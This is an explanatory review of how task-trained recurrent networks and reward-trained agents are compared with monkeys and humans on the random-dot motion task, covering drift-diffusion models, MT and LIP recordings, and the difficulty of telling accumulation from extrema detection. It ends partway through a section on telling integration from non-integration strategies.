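# Trained Neural Networks as Models of How Animals and Humans Make Decisions

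## What is being compared when a trained network stands in for a deciding brain?

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another along connections of adjustable strength. Neuroscientists use these networks as stand-ins for brains that make decisions. They take a task that monkeys, rats or people already perform in the laboratory, adjust the connections until a network performs it too, and then look for similarities between the network and the animal. As Song, Yang and Wang (2017) point out in *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, networks are attractive because experimenters know every connection and every unit's activity in them, whereas they can record only part of the circuit behind an animal's choice.

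Most of this research concerns perceptual decisions, which are choices about noisy sensory evidence. For example, a driver in fog makes one when judging whether the lights ahead are coming closer. Laboratories prefer tasks that are easier to control.

### The random-dot task

In the random-dot task, a subject, usually a rhesus monkey but sometimes a person, watches a cloud of flickering dots. Some dots move together in one direction while the rest jump at random, and the subject reports the direction by looking at one of two targets. Coherence is the share of dots that move together. The direction is obvious at 100% coherence, but at 0% there is no right answer, and experimenters reward a random half of the responses.

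Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (1992), in *The Analysis of Visual Motion*, designed their display so that no single dot would reveal the direction of motion. A signal dot reappeared 45 milliseconds later, displaced by a fixed distance in the signal direction, but its chance of being a signal dot again was only as high as the coherence (which they called "correlation"). Below 10% coherence, almost no dot lasted more than two such steps, so following one dot with the eye is useless and the subject has to pool many brief motion signals across space and time. Their monkeys watched for two seconds, then made an eye movement, and earned a drop of water or juice if they were right. The monkeys needed four to six months of training to perform comparably to a human over a wide range of displays.

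Plotting choices against the strength of the evidence gives the psychometric curve. Britten and colleagues fitted it with the formula

p = 1 − 0.5 exp[−(c/α)^β]

where p is the probability of a correct choice, c is the coherence, α is the coherence at which the animal is right 82% of the time (its threshold), and β sets how steeply the curve rises. In one typical session α was 6.1% and β was 1.17. With those values the formula gives about 69% correct at a coherence of 3.2% and about 95% at 12.8%. Other researchers plot the share of rightward choices against signed coherence, negative for leftward motion and positive for rightward, which turns the same data into an S-shaped curve.

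When the viewing time is fixed, the experiment doesn't show how long the decision took. In the reaction-time version of the task, the monkey can answer whenever it likes. *BioE332 Lecture 2* (Boahen, 2013) reproduces measurements from such an experiment with two monkeys. Their mean response times for choices of one of the two targets were as follows.

| Coherence | Correct choices | Errors |
|---|---|---|
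| 3.2% | 795 ms | 819 ms |
| 6.4% | 759 ms | 838 ms |
| 12.8% | 672 ms | 777 ms |
| 25.6% | 532 ms | one error only |
| 51.2% | 409 ms | none |

At 0% coherence the mean response time was 824 ms, so weak motion made decisions slower as well as less accurate. Fast answers did not bring the reward sooner, because the experimenters withheld it until at least 800 ms after the motion began for one animal and 1,200 ms for the other. The monkeys still answered strong motion in about 0.4 seconds, which suggests that response times track the decision more than the reward. Both monkeys also had lower thresholds when they timed themselves than when they saw exactly one second of motion (6.8% against 9.1% in one animal, 8.0% against 10.9% in the other). Their errors were slower than their correct choices, which was hard to explain with the simplest theory of how such decisions work.

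### What the recordings showed

The search for the neural basis of this behaviour has focused mainly on two areas of the monkey's cortex. One is the middle temporal area, MT, a visual area where most neurons respond to motion in a preferred direction. Britten and colleagues recorded 216 MT neurons in three monkeys during the task, matching the size, speed, direction and position of the dots to each neuron's preferences. To compare a neuron with a monkey on the same scale, they imagined an observer who sees only the neuron's spike counts (spikes are the electrical impulses neurons send). The observer gets one count from motion in the preferred direction and one from motion in the opposite direction, and guesses that the larger came from the preferred direction. The observer's success rate at each coherence forms a curve of the same shape as the psychometric curve. In the session where the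 monkey's threshold was 6.1%, the neuron's was 4.4%.

Most MT neurons were about as sensitive as their monkey, though the spread was wide. One neuron had a threshold of 4.7% when its monkey's was 13.0%, and another had a threshold of 27.0% when its monkey's was 3.1%. The comparison may favour the neurons a little, because the imagined observer uses the spike count from the whole two-second trial, and the analysis doesn't show that the monkey also added up evidence for that long.

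The other area is the lateral intraparietal area, LIP, in the parietal lobe, which helps to control where the eyes go. In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026) write that an MT neuron holds a steady firing rate that depends on the direction and coherence of the motion, whereas in LIP the change in firing rate depends on them. When the monkey is going to choose the target that an LIP neuron responds to, the neuron's rate climbs, and stronger motion makes it climb faster. Krajbich (2026) reports in *The Drift Diffusion Model* that the rate reaches about the same level just before the eye movement, whatever the coherence. MT activity therefore looks like momentary evidence, while LIP activity looks like a running total that stops at a fixed amount.

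LIP activity is hard to interpret because LIP neurons fire for places the animal is about to look at, and in the standard task the animal answers with its eyes. On the usual interpretation, which *A conflict between spatial selection and evidence accumulation in area LIP* describes, the same neurons accumulate evidence for a choice and select the target. The eye movement also shows both what the animal decided and when it finished deciding. *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* describes a task that separates the two. Two macaques first looked at a neutral blue target, which switched off the dots and marked the end of the decision, and then looked at one of two red targets to report the direction. Researchers also dispute whether the animal needs LIP to make the choice.

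### Adding up noisy samples

The standard account of these findings is evidence accumulation, in which the brain adds up noisy samples over time until the total reaches a threshold that triggers a choice. Its usual mathematical form is the drift-diffusion model. During the Second World War, the statisticians Abraham Wald and George Barnard independently worked out how to decide between two hypotheses from a stream of unreliable data, and psychologists later applied the same mathematics to human choices.

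Let x be the running total of evidence for "right" over "left". In a short time dt it changes by

dx = v dt + s dW

The drift rate v is the average evidence arriving per unit of time. It is positive for rightward motion, negative for leftward motion, and larger in magnitude when coherence is higher. The term s dW is the noise, where dW is a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance dt, and s scales it. The total starts at zero. The decider answers "right" if the total reaches the upper bound, +b, and "left" if it reaches the lower bound, −b. The response time is the time taken to reach a bound plus a constant for steps other than deciding, such as launching the eye movement.

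A small calculation shows why adding up evidence helps. Suppose that evidence comes in independent samples from a normal distribution with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 1, and that the positive mean stands for rightward motion. A decider who looks at one sample and answers "right" if it is above zero will be correct with probability Φ(0.2) ≈ 0.58, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. If the decider adds ten samples, the total has a mean of 10 × 0.2 = 2 and, because variances add, a standard deviation of √10 ≈ 3.16. The probability that the total is above zero is then Φ(2/3.16) ≈ 0.74. With forty samples, it is about 0.90. Accuracy improves because the signal grows in proportion to the number of samples and the noise only with its square root, but each additional sample helps less than the one before.

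In that example the decider fixes the number of samples beforehand, whereas a decider with bounds stops when it has enough evidence. For the continuous model the probability of a correct choice is 1/(1 + exp(−2vb/s²)) and the mean decision time is (b/v) tanh(vb/s²). With v = 0.2 and s = 1, a bound of about 2.6 yields the same 74% correct, but the average decision takes about six units of time instead of the ten that the fixed rule needs, because a clear run of evidence ends the trial early. More generally, *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, by Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, describes the model as the fastest possible decider for a given accuracy in a two-choice task. Raising the bound increases accuracy but makes decisions slower, which is the speed-accuracy trade-off. Lowering the drift makes decisions both slower and less accurate, as in the monkeys' response times.

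Psychologists also use the model to find out why someone is slow, by estimating the drift, the bound and the other parameters from that person's accuracy and response times. In experiments described in *The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008), harder stimuli lowered the quality of the evidence, while instructions to be fast or accurate changed how much evidence people required before answering.

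The simplest version, with a fixed drift and bounds equally far from the start, predicts that errors take exactly as long as correct choices, but the monkeys' errors took longer. Krajbich credits Roger Ratcliff with fixing this in 1978 by letting the drift rate vary from trial to trial. Trials with a low drift are slow and produce most of the errors, so errors are slower on average. This change accounts for the slow errors but adds a parameter, and a good fit is weaker evidence for a more flexible model. It also remains open whether the bounds close in over time and whether early evidence leaks away. Extrema detection, a rival rule in which the decider adds nothing up and waits for one sample extreme enough to trigger a choice, can imitate some of the same behaviour.

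### How a network comes to do the task

Adding up requires memory. A network whose signals run only from input to output meets each moment afresh, which is why models of these decisions are generally recurrent neural networks (RNNs), whose units feed back on each other so that the present state depends on past input. A common update rule is

h(t) = (1 − d) h(t−1) + d [W r(t−1) + U u(t) + k] + noise, with r = max(0, h)

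Here h(t) lists the internal states of the units at step t, and r lists their firing rates, which cannot fall below zero. The input u might be the momentary evidence for left and right. W holds the strengths of the connections among the units, U those of the connections from the input, and k is a constant for each unit. The number d says how much of its state a unit loses per step. Song and colleagues used steps of 10 ms and units with a time constant of 100 ms, which makes d equal to 0.1. (Their networks had additional gates that regulate memory and input; with the gates fully open, their equations reduce to this one.)

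A single unit that loses a tenth of its state at each step gets exactly that tenth back if it has a connection to itself of strength 1. It also adds a tenth of the new input at each step, so it accumulates evidence as the drift-diffusion model requires. If the connection is weakened to 0.9, the unit loses 1% of its total per step, and only about 37% of the earliest evidence is left after one second. A network can therefore accumulate perfectly, with some loss, or hardly at all, depending on W. The networks of Song and colleagues had 100 units, each with input from ten others. Nobody built accumulation into the connections, so whatever the networks ended up doing came from training.

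In supervised training, the researcher specifies a target output for each trial, for instance a signal that should stay flat while the dots are on and then rise in the channel for "left". Monkeys never see such a target. The network starts with random connections and receives simulated evidence, and the error is the gap between its actual output and the target. A procedure called backpropagation through time works backwards through the steps of the trial to compute how much each connection contributed to the error. Every connection then shifts slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and after thousands of trials the network does the task. Song and colleagues add that the output is graded, so the researcher has to choose a threshold after training before the network can be said to have decided at a particular moment.

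In reward training, the network is an agent that observes, acts and learns from reward. At every 10 ms step, the agent of Song and colleagues could keep its gaze fixed, choose left or choose right. A correct choice earned +1, a wrong one 0, and breaking fixation too early −1. The network outputs a probability for each action, and the program draws an action from these probabilities. After a batch of trials, the REINFORCE algorithm compares the reward that followed each action with the reward expected at that point, and makes the action more probable if the result was better than expected and less probable if it was worse. A second network, the value network, learns to predict the expected reward. Like an animal rewarded with juice, the agent learns how good its action was but is never shown the correct answer. The learning computation is less lifelike, because REINFORCE here still relies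 on backpropagation through time.

Both methods yield task-trained networks. The researcher adjusts the connections until the network performs the task well, without using brain data. To make a data-fitted network, the researcher instead adjusts the connections until the network reproduces the recorded choices or neural activity of particular subjects, including their mistakes. Because fitting builds in a resemblance to the subject, only the network's performance on data held back from fitting can count as evidence for it. When a task-trained network resembles an animal whose data it was not fitted to, the resemblance needs explaining, and one attractive explanation is that the task itself pushes any learner towards the animal's solution. In practice the line between the two kinds of network can blur. A researcher who tries several noise levels and keeps the one that makes the network's curves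 look most like a monkey's has done some fitting by hand.

### Alike in what respect?

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and why. For the random dots, the problem is to infer a direction from noisy samples and to earn as much reward as possible in the time available. The algorithmic level concerns the procedure for solving it. Accumulating evidence to a bound and waiting for one extreme sample are different algorithms for the same problem. The implementation level concerns the physical parts, which are spiking neurons in MT and LIP for the brain and numbers in a computer's memory for the network.

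A network can decide "like" a monkey at one level of description but not at another. Every network that does the task solves the same computational problem as the monkey, because the researcher set that problem, and hardly any has parts that resemble the monkey's. The claims worth arguing about mostly concern the algorithm. Wispinski and colleagues explicitly compare their agents with primates at this level and leave aside details closer to the implementation, such as how much a neuron's spike count varies. Bogacz and colleagues analysed six models of two-choice decisions and showed that all but one can be reduced to the drift-diffusion model. Models with different internal arrangements may therefore carry out the same algorithm, and their choices and response times may not reveal which arrangement produced them.

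When a network and an animal solve the same task and look alike on some measure, we can sometimes conclude very little about the animal. A pocket calculator and a schoolchild both get 56 for 7 × 8, but this isn't evidence that the child works in binary. In the random-dot motion task, almost any device that extracts some information about direction from the dots will do better as coherence rises, so the task itself nearly guarantees a rising psychometric curve in both network and monkey. Agreement is informative when a system that decided in some other way would have failed to show it.

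How closely a network must match the brain also depends on the researcher's question. Some researchers want to know how the animal decides, and they treat the network as a hypothesis about the mechanism. Wispinski and colleagues ask why primates have the mechanism they have, and train agents to see whether reward and noisy evidence are enough to produce it. Their agents don't need to match the brain in detail but must develop the same mechanism, so the researchers still have to compare the agents with the brain.

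Researchers use four kinds of evidence to compare a network with a brain. Behavioural evidence comes from comparing their accuracy, response times and patterns of error. Activity evidence comes from comparing the responses of the network's units with recordings from neurons during the same task. Predictive evidence comes from testing whether the network predicts something about the animal that its builders had not yet measured or had not used to build it. Interventional evidence comes from changing something inside the brain or network and measuring the effect on its choices. In *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006) electrically stimulated clusters of LIP neurons while monkeys judged the direction of moving dots. A researcher can similarly alter the activity of a network's units and see whether its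 choices shift in the same way.

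## What does an agent learn when it is rewarded for perceptual decisions?

Agents trained by reward learn under conditions like those of a monkey working for juice, so researchers have used them to test whether the task alone can teach a learner to decide as monkeys do.

In an early attempt in 2017, Song and colleagues gave an agent two streams of noisy numbers, one for left and one for right. Starting from random connections, it reached its target performance after about 7,000 trials, and activity in some of its units ramped up as it does in LIP neurons. The reviewers for *eLife* doubted how much this explained. One asked which assumptions gave the model its explanatory power, and whether the resemblance would disappear if the researchers changed them. In their published reply, Song and colleagues described the simple perceptual tasks as a sanity check that reward could teach what supervised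 training had already taught.

Quax and van Gerven (2018), in *Emergent mechanisms of evidence integration in recurrent neural networks*, trained an agent to tell two handwritten digits apart through visual noise that changed at every step. The agent could name a digit or request another observation, up to 50 per trial. It requested more observations when the noise was heavier, although it was never given the noise level. After training on only two noise levels (0% and 75% of the pixels replaced), it also handled levels up to 97%. Two groups of its units each increased their activity for one digit and decreased it for the other, more slowly when the noise was heavier, as LIP neurons do in the dots task.

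Wispinski and colleagues (2026) gave agents the moving dots as pixels and tried removing some of the ingredients. They defined a "primate-like" agent as one whose accuracy and speed vary with difficulty as an animal's do, and which can trade one for the other. Its internal activity must contain both momentary and accumulated evidence. It must also change its mind as new evidence arrives, and these changes must be visible in both its activity and its movements.

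### From pixels to a choice

The agent saw a 55 × 55 pixel image of seven dots inside a circular window, at 60 frames per second. As in the monkeys' display, the coherence was each dot's chance of carrying the signal. On training trials it was 0%, 3.2%, 6.4%, 12.8%, 25.6%, 51.2% or 100%. With only seven dots, about 80% of displacements at 3.2% coherence carry no signal, because all seven dots jump at random (0.968⁷ ≈ 0.80).

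A correct answer while the dots were visible earned +1 and a wrong one earned 0. Answering before the dots appeared or after they vanished earned a reward of −0.1, and waiting carried no penalty. The paper's methods section prints the −0.1 as +0.1, but its task diagram shows −0.1. *Adaptive decision making in dynamic environments by artificial and biological agents* (Wispinski, 2023), a doctoral thesis that contains an earlier version of the study, also gives −0.1.

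The network always received the latest four frames because a single frame shows no movement and the display, like those in many laboratories, interleaved three sets of dots. The dots in frame 1 reappeared in new positions in frame 4, those in frame 2 reappeared in frame 5, and so on. Four frames are therefore the shortest stretch that contains a dot's old and new positions, and they make up one sample of motion.

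The first layer of the network was convolutional, so it applied the same small filters at every position in the picture. It had 64 filters, each covering 5 × 5 pixels over the four frames. A filter with positive weights on one pixel in the oldest frame and on the pixel three places to its right in the newest would respond most strongly where a dot had jumped three pixels rightwards. The network added up each filter's responses over the whole picture, which left 64 numbers. The filters' weights came from training, so any motion detectors had to be learned.

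These numbers went to 128 long short-term memory (LSTM) units, along with signals showing whether the task was on and what the agent had last done and earned. An LSTM unit is a recurrent unit with a protected memory, the cell state c, which it updates by the rule

c(t) = f(t) c(t−1) + i(t) g(t)

where g is the new content, i is a gate between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it enters, and f is a gate that sets how much of the old memory survives. If f and i both stay near 1 and g carries the momentary evidence, the cell state is a running total. Training must still find such values, but this design makes accumulation easy to reach. Wispinski and colleagues picked recurrent units of this kind partly because Song and colleagues had already shown that similar ones could approximate accumulation. They likewise chose convolution over stacked frames partly because earlier networks built that way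 had reproduced properties of area MT. The accumulation was not written into the network by hand, then, but the designers had reason to expect it.

### Learning when to stop looking

After the LSTM layer and one further layer, the network split into two outputs, the actor and the critic. The actor gave a probability for each of three actions: left, right and wait. The critic gave one number, V, its prediction of the reward still to come. Learning depends on the difference between what the critic predicted and what followed:

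δ = r + γ V(next step) − V(this step)

Here r is the reward just received and γ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay. If γ is 0.99 and the critic's prediction rises from 0.80 to 0.85 after the agent waits one step, then δ = 0 + 0.99 × 0.85 − 0.80 ≈ 0.04. The outcome was slightly better than predicted, so training makes waiting more probable in that situation. The algorithm, proximal policy optimization, combines such differences over several steps and limits how much the probabilities can change in one update.

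The critic is useful only during training, because the actor alone chooses the actions. The value network of Song and colleagues had the same role. It was a separate recurrent network that read the activity of the decision network, and learning sometimes succeeded without it, but much less reliably. They compared its role with experiments in which animals need the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, or the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, to learn or adapt but not to carry out a skill they already have. In a task that offered different amounts of two juices, the value network also developed units resembling orbitofrontal neurons, some tracking the value of an offer, others the value of the chosen option or the choice itself. The comparison remained a suggestion, and the reviewers complained that the researchers had not simulated damage to the value network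 to see whether the deficits matched those of animals.

The discount rate gives the agent a reason to decide quickly. To see how much each extra sample of motion helps, Wispinski and colleagues built an accumulator by hand. It had one filter matched to the exact displacement of leftward dots and another for rightward dots, and it summed the difference between their responses without any loss. Averaged over the coherences, it was right on 80.3% of trials after one sample, 86.2% after two and 89.1% after three. Counting the delay from the first sample, an agent with those accuracies would have the following expected reward.

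| Discount rate γ | Present worth of +1 ten steps away | Answer after 1 sample | Answer after 2 | Answer after 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.803 | 0.828 | 0.821 |
| 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.803 | 0.845 | 0.856 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.803 | 0.853 | 0.873 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.803 | 0.862 | 0.891 |

When the discount factor γ is 0.96, the gain in accuracy from a third sample doesn't make up for the delay, so the agent should stop after two. With the higher values of γ, it should keep sampling. A trained agent can do better than any strategy that always takes the same number of samples, since it can answer quickly when the motion is clear and wait when it isn't.

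Other researchers have discouraged slow decisions in different ways. Quax and van Gerven discounted future reward and, in one experiment, also penalized the agent 0.005 or 0.01 for every extra observation. Frank (2024) addresses the problem that recurrent networks usually train on sequences of fixed length and so do not model decision time. It adds a separate controller, trained by reinforcement learning, that adjusts how many steps the network takes.

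It is far from clear that animals discount at anything like these rates. Song and colleagues used discounting only when the agent could choose its response time, and their rewards lost about a tenth of their value per second. With γ = 0.99 and 60 steps per second, a reward loses about 45% per second. Wispinski and colleagues found their settings through an informal search. Wispinski's thesis also reports a different task, in which agents gathered food from patches that ran out. The agents left the patches at nearly the best time only when the calculation of that time included discounting, whereas many animals come close to the best time calculated without it. Wispinski suggests training agents to maximise their average rate of reward instead. The discount rate is best read as a setting that puts some time pressure on the agent, and the match with animals should not depend on its exact value.

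### Choices and response times

The trained agents were faster and more accurate when coherence was high, and a smooth S-shaped curve fit their choices almost perfectly. They failed to respond on only 0.35% of trials. Ten agents that answered with simulated eye movements averaged 93.3% correct, compared with 80.3% for the hand-built accumulator when it used one sample. Their accuracy passed 80.3% after about a million training steps, and Wispinski and colleagues conclude from this that the agents had begun to use several samples.

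An agent could beat the 80.3% line without adding up samples. The line is the limit of one sensible detector, and nobody has ruled out that another could extract more from four frames. More seriously, an agent could look at many samples and respond to a single extreme one, and agents without any memory also beat the line.

To test the trade-off between speed and accuracy, the researchers trained 15 agents at each of the four discount rates in the table. Agents with higher rates had steeper psychometric curves and took longer to answer. Based on the fitted line, response times differed by roughly 450 milliseconds between γ = 0.96 and γ = 1.0. No group developed a left or right bias. Quax and van Gerven obtained a similar trade-off by penalizing their agent for observations. The agent answered sooner and lost accuracy only on the noisiest trials, where it also reduced its observations most.

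These results show that the agents respond to incentives, as expected from reward training. Each agent learned one fixed trade-off between speed and accuracy, so the results compare agents trained under different incentives, not one agent's behaviour as its incentives change. By contrast, the same monkey can favour speed in one session and accuracy in another when experimenters change the rewards, and a person can do so on request.

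The agents also responded much faster than people. On the graphs that compare them, the response-time axis runs to 0.6 seconds for the agents and 6 seconds for the people. The agents' behavior varied less, too. In the arm task, S-shaped curves accounted for 99.8% of the variation in the agents' choices and 95.7% in the people's. Wispinski and colleagues attribute both differences to the lack of delays and noise in the agents' simulated nerves and muscles. During testing, the agent always took its most probable action, which removed another source of variability. We can therefore compare the direction of the effects, such as slower responses to weaker motion, but comparing their size makes little sense.

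The criteria also leave out the relative speed of errors and correct choices, which would have been harder to match. The monkeys in the first section took longer to make errors than correct choices. Quax and van Gerven found the reverse in their agent, which made more observations before correct answers than before errors. They point out that subjects under pressure to respond quickly can also show this pattern, and their agent earned nothing if it ran out of time. The relative speed of errors depends on how a system reaches its decision, so it is more informative about that process than the fact that hard trials take longer.

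### Units compared with MT and LIP

Wispinski and colleagues couldn't tell from behaviour alone how the agents decided, so they examined the units in the networks. They compared the 64 outputs of the convolutional layer with area MT, and the LSTM layer with area LIP. About 75% of the convolutional units gave a sustained response that varied with coherence, as MT neurons do. In about 73% of the LSTM units, activity built up at a rate that varied with coherence. When activity was aligned to the moment of response, some LSTM units appeared to reach a threshold, which seemed to fall as the trial went on.

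The percentages overstate the resemblance to a monkey's cortex. The researchers tested whether each unit's activity changed with coherence, separately for each direction of motion, and counted the unit if either test gave p < 0.05. With two tests, about one unresponsive unit in ten would pass by chance. Most of the units that passed did so for both directions (63% of the convolutional units and 66% of the LSTM units), and some of these responded in the same way to leftward and rightward motion. Such a unit can signal that the motion is strong but not its direction. Quax and van Gerven found a group of units in their agent that tracked the noise level regardless of which digit was present.

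The measure of build-up has another weakness. The slope was the change in activity between the start of the motion and the first step at which the network had received full motion, so a unit that jumped with the first sample and then stayed level would pass this test without accumulating anything. The time course of individual units, which Wispinski and colleagues show for a representative agent, is stronger evidence. In the example LSTM unit, activity rises or falls gradually until the response, and faster for stronger motion. We would expect this of a running total, but chosen examples are weak evidence of how much of the layer takes part.

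The researchers chose the labels MT and LIP themselves. Any network that turns pictures into actions will have an early layer closer to the picture and a later one closer to the action. It's not surprising that the early layer represents the current motion, especially since it has no memory beyond four frames. The accumulation in the later layer is the interesting part of the comparison, but a falling threshold differs from the roughly constant level that LIP activity reaches before an eye movement. Quax and van Gerven saw no fixed threshold in their agent either. The agent drew its actions at random from its probabilities, so it could respond before or after its activity reached any particular level.

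Wispinski's thesis tests the analogy more directly, in an experiment that the 2026 paper omits. He raised or lowered the activity of single units throughout the motion and measured the effect on the agent's choices, as Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen had done with electrical stimulation in monkeys. In drift-diffusion terms, extra activity in an MT-like unit should act as additional motion and shift the curves of choices and response times sideways along the coherence axis. Extra activity in an LIP-like unit should act as a head start for one answer, making choices of that answer more frequent and faster and choices of the other slower. In a representative agent, the effects of stimulating convolutional and LSTM units qualitatively matched these two predictions.

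Because the units changed the choices, this is better evidence than a correlation with coherence that the two layers do different jobs. However, the experimenter had selected the units for their preference for left or right, and the match is in the shape of the curves. A unit anywhere in the network that feeds the "right" output should make rightward answers more common, so the part of the result that bears on accumulation is the difference between a sideways shift and a head start.

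### Changes of mind

Neuroscientists have read changes of mind from the activity of monkeys' neurons during a trial. Wispinski and colleagues applied the same method to the LSTM layer. They trained a decoder, a logistic regression, to predict the agent's choice from the activity at the moment it responded. Then they applied the decoder to every earlier step of the trial. Its output was the logarithm of the odds of "right" over "left":

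DV = log [P(right | activity) / P(left | activity)] = β₀ + β₁r₁ + … + βₙrₙ

where r₁ to rₙ are the activities of the units and the β values are weights that the decoder learned. If DV favours left early in a trial and the agent finally chooses right, it has apparently changed its mind. To avoid counting mere wobbles, the researchers required DV to go at least ten units past its average starting value on the side of the rejected answer, and to stay there for four steps, or about 22 milliseconds in these agents. Ten units of log odds correspond to a factor of about 22,000, so the rule was strict. They report that most other reasonable settings gave similar results.

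The changes were more common when coherence was low, and more of them corrected an error than reversed a correct choice. Monkeys show both patterns. The researchers present the analysis for one representative agent and say the results extend to the others.

The drift-diffusion model predicts both patterns, so this finding is a reasonable check on the previous one but not an independent second line of evidence for accumulation. When the drift is weak, the running total wanders and more often visits the wrong side first. With a constant drift and equal bounds, each path that starts towards the wrong answer and ends at the right one has a mirror image that does the opposite. The first path is more probable than the second by a factor equal to the ratio of correct choices to errors, so an accumulator that is right 75% of the time will make three corrective changes for every erroneous one.

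### Reaching with an arm

Eye movements are too brief to leave time to reconsider, so Wispinski and colleagues trained ten more agents to reach for a target with a simulated arm. The actor now controlled the forces at the shoulder and elbow, and the dots kept moving until the fingertip touched the left or right target. The agent also earned a tiny reward for moving the fingertip forward, because learning was slower and less reliable without it. For comparison, 13 people each did about 400 trials of a similar task, reaching for targets on an upright screen. They were not told whether their choices were right.

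Both the people and the agents moved along more curved paths when the motion was weak. Sometimes they set off towards one target and switched to the other, more often on hard trials. In the people, corrective switches clearly outnumbered erroneous ones (p ≈ 0.00003). In the agents, the difference was marginal. A one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction, gave p = 0.048, and an ordinary two-tailed test would give about 0.096. The prediction was reasonable because earlier experiments had found the pattern in people, but a result this close to the 0.05 threshold could easily fail to repeat. Training the arm agents took about 12 hours on 20 processor cores, so checking the result with a larger group would take fairly little compute.

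Before every reach, the researchers held the agent's arm still until the network had received four frames of motion. People have a natural delay because signals take time to travel from the eye to the arm. The agents had no such delay, so people and agents might change course in mid-reach for different reasons. A person may be responding to evidence that was already travelling from the eye to the arm when the hand set off, whereas the agent can only react to what has just reached its network.

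The people also rated their confidence by touching a point on a line. The agent couldn't do this, so the researchers used the critic's output just before the fingertip touched the target. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so this output approximates the agent's expected chance of being right. It rose with coherence much as the people's ratings did.

The critic's output should increase with motion strength, because training adjusts the critic to predict reward and stronger motion leads to more reward. The agent does not use this prediction when it acts and was not rewarded for reporting it. The critic's output is therefore a proxy for confidence only in a limited sense, whereas a person's confidence rating is a judgement about their own decision, made without feedback.

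Song and colleagues had earlier given a reward-trained agent a more demanding test, first used with monkeys. On a random half of the trials, after the motion ended, the agent could take a certain reward of 0.7 instead of choosing left or right for a reward of 1 if correct. An agent that maximises reward should take the certain reward when its chance of being right is below 70%. The agent took it more often when the motion had been weak or brief. When it declined, it was right more often than on trials with motion of the same strength and duration but no such offer. Its decision must therefore have depended on how good its evidence was on that particular trial, which means its confidence affected what it did. Monkeys show the same pattern.

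### Taking away the noise or the memory

Wispinski concedes in the thesis that extensions of the drift-diffusion model can reproduce most of these results with fewer than ten parameters, while the agents have hundreds of thousands. The argument for the larger model is that it learned to accumulate evidence, see the dots and move the arm. Because this argument depends on knowing what the learning required, Wispinski and colleagues trained two more groups of nine agents, changing one thing in each group.

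The first group trained only on dots with 100% coherence. These agents learned the task, but on average they were no more accurate than the 80.3% possible from a single sample. This makes sense because one sample is enough when every dot moves the same way, and discounting reduces the reward if an agent takes another. The researchers conclude that noise in the environment was necessary for accumulation to emerge.

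The evidence for this is thinner than for the main result. The average accuracy of nine agents did not differ significantly from the line, but memoryless agents had already shown that this line is a poor test of accumulation. The thesis also contains a counterexample. The food-gathering agents learned in a world without added noise, yet their recurrent units showed activity that looked like accumulation. Wispinski suggests that a complicated three-dimensional world, where small movements change much of what the agent senses, may have the same effect as noise, but he describes the analysis of the foraging agents as only correlational. It is safer to conclude only that noise mattered in the dots task.

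For the second group, the researchers replaced the LSTM layer with the same number of ordinary units, which have no memory. These agents could still detect motion because they received four frames at a time, and they learned faster than the first group. Their average accuracy was well above 80.3%, and their choices and response times varied with coherence in much the same way as in the agents with memory. Their convolutional units also tracked the momentary motion. But when the researchers aligned activity to the moment of response, the units that had replaced the LSTM changed only on the last step, with no gradual buildup. They concluded that these agents used extrema detection instead of accumulation.

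A network without memory can't keep a running total, so this group was certain not to accumulate evidence. No one could have known in advance, though, that these networks would do the task so well, or that their accuracy and response times would show so little sign of this internal difference.

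## Does behaving like an animal mean deciding in the same way?

Agents without memory produce the usual curves of accuracy and response time, so those curves can't show that a decider accumulates evidence. A calculation shows how closely such an agent can match an accumulator. In the first section, an accumulator that added ten samples with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 1 was right about 74% of the time. Suppose an extrema detector instead looks at up to ten samples, answers "right" at the first one above 1.5 or "left" at the first one below −1.5, and guesses if none crosses either threshold.

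If the samples have a mean of 0.34, each one exceeds 1.5 with probability 1 − Φ(1.16) ≈ 0.123 and falls below −1.5 with probability Φ(−1.84) ≈ 0.033. Each sample therefore crosses a threshold with probability 0.156, and the crossing is in the correct direction 0.123/0.156 ≈ 79% of the time. All ten samples stay between the thresholds with probability 0.844¹⁰ ≈ 0.18. The detector's accuracy is 0.82 × 0.79 + 0.18 × 0.5 ≈ 0.74, the same as the accumulator's.

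If a change in coherence multiplies both means by the same factor, the match also holds at other difficulties, so the two psychometric curves are almost identical.

| Motion strength | Accumulator: mean of samples | Accumulator: correct | Detector: mean of samples | Detector: correct | Detector: average samples to a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.10 | 62.4% | 0.17 | 62.4% | 7.2 |
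| As above | 0.20 | 73.6% | 0.34 | 73.6% | 6.4 |
| Double | 0.40 | 89.7% | 0.68 | 89.8% | 4.5 |
| Four times | 0.80 | 99.4% | 1.36 | 99.4% | 2.2 |

The detector needs a signal 1.7 times as strong in each sample. An experimenter sets the coherence on the screen but can't observe how strong the resulting evidence is inside the subject, so either rule fits the choices. In the last column, the detector has no time limit and answers faster when the motion is stronger. Its errors take as long as its correct answers because the chance of crossing each threshold is the same at every step. The simplest drift-diffusion model also predicts equal times, so the monkeys' slow errors are equally strong evidence against both.

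### Why the two rules are hard to tell apart

In *Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making*, Stine, Zylberberg and colleagues (2020) simulated both rules in the standard versions of the task, along with a "snapshot" decider that uses only one sample, taken at a random moment.

When every trial lasted the same time, all three deciders produced S-shaped psychometric curves with the same slope. Researchers often also measure the psychophysical kernel, adding brief pulses of motion at random times to see how much a pulse at each moment affects the choice. The snapshot decider and the extrema detector also produced flat kernels, which many researchers have taken as a sign that a subject weighs the whole stimulus equally. Each of their choices depended on one brief moment, but that moment fell early on some trials and late on others.

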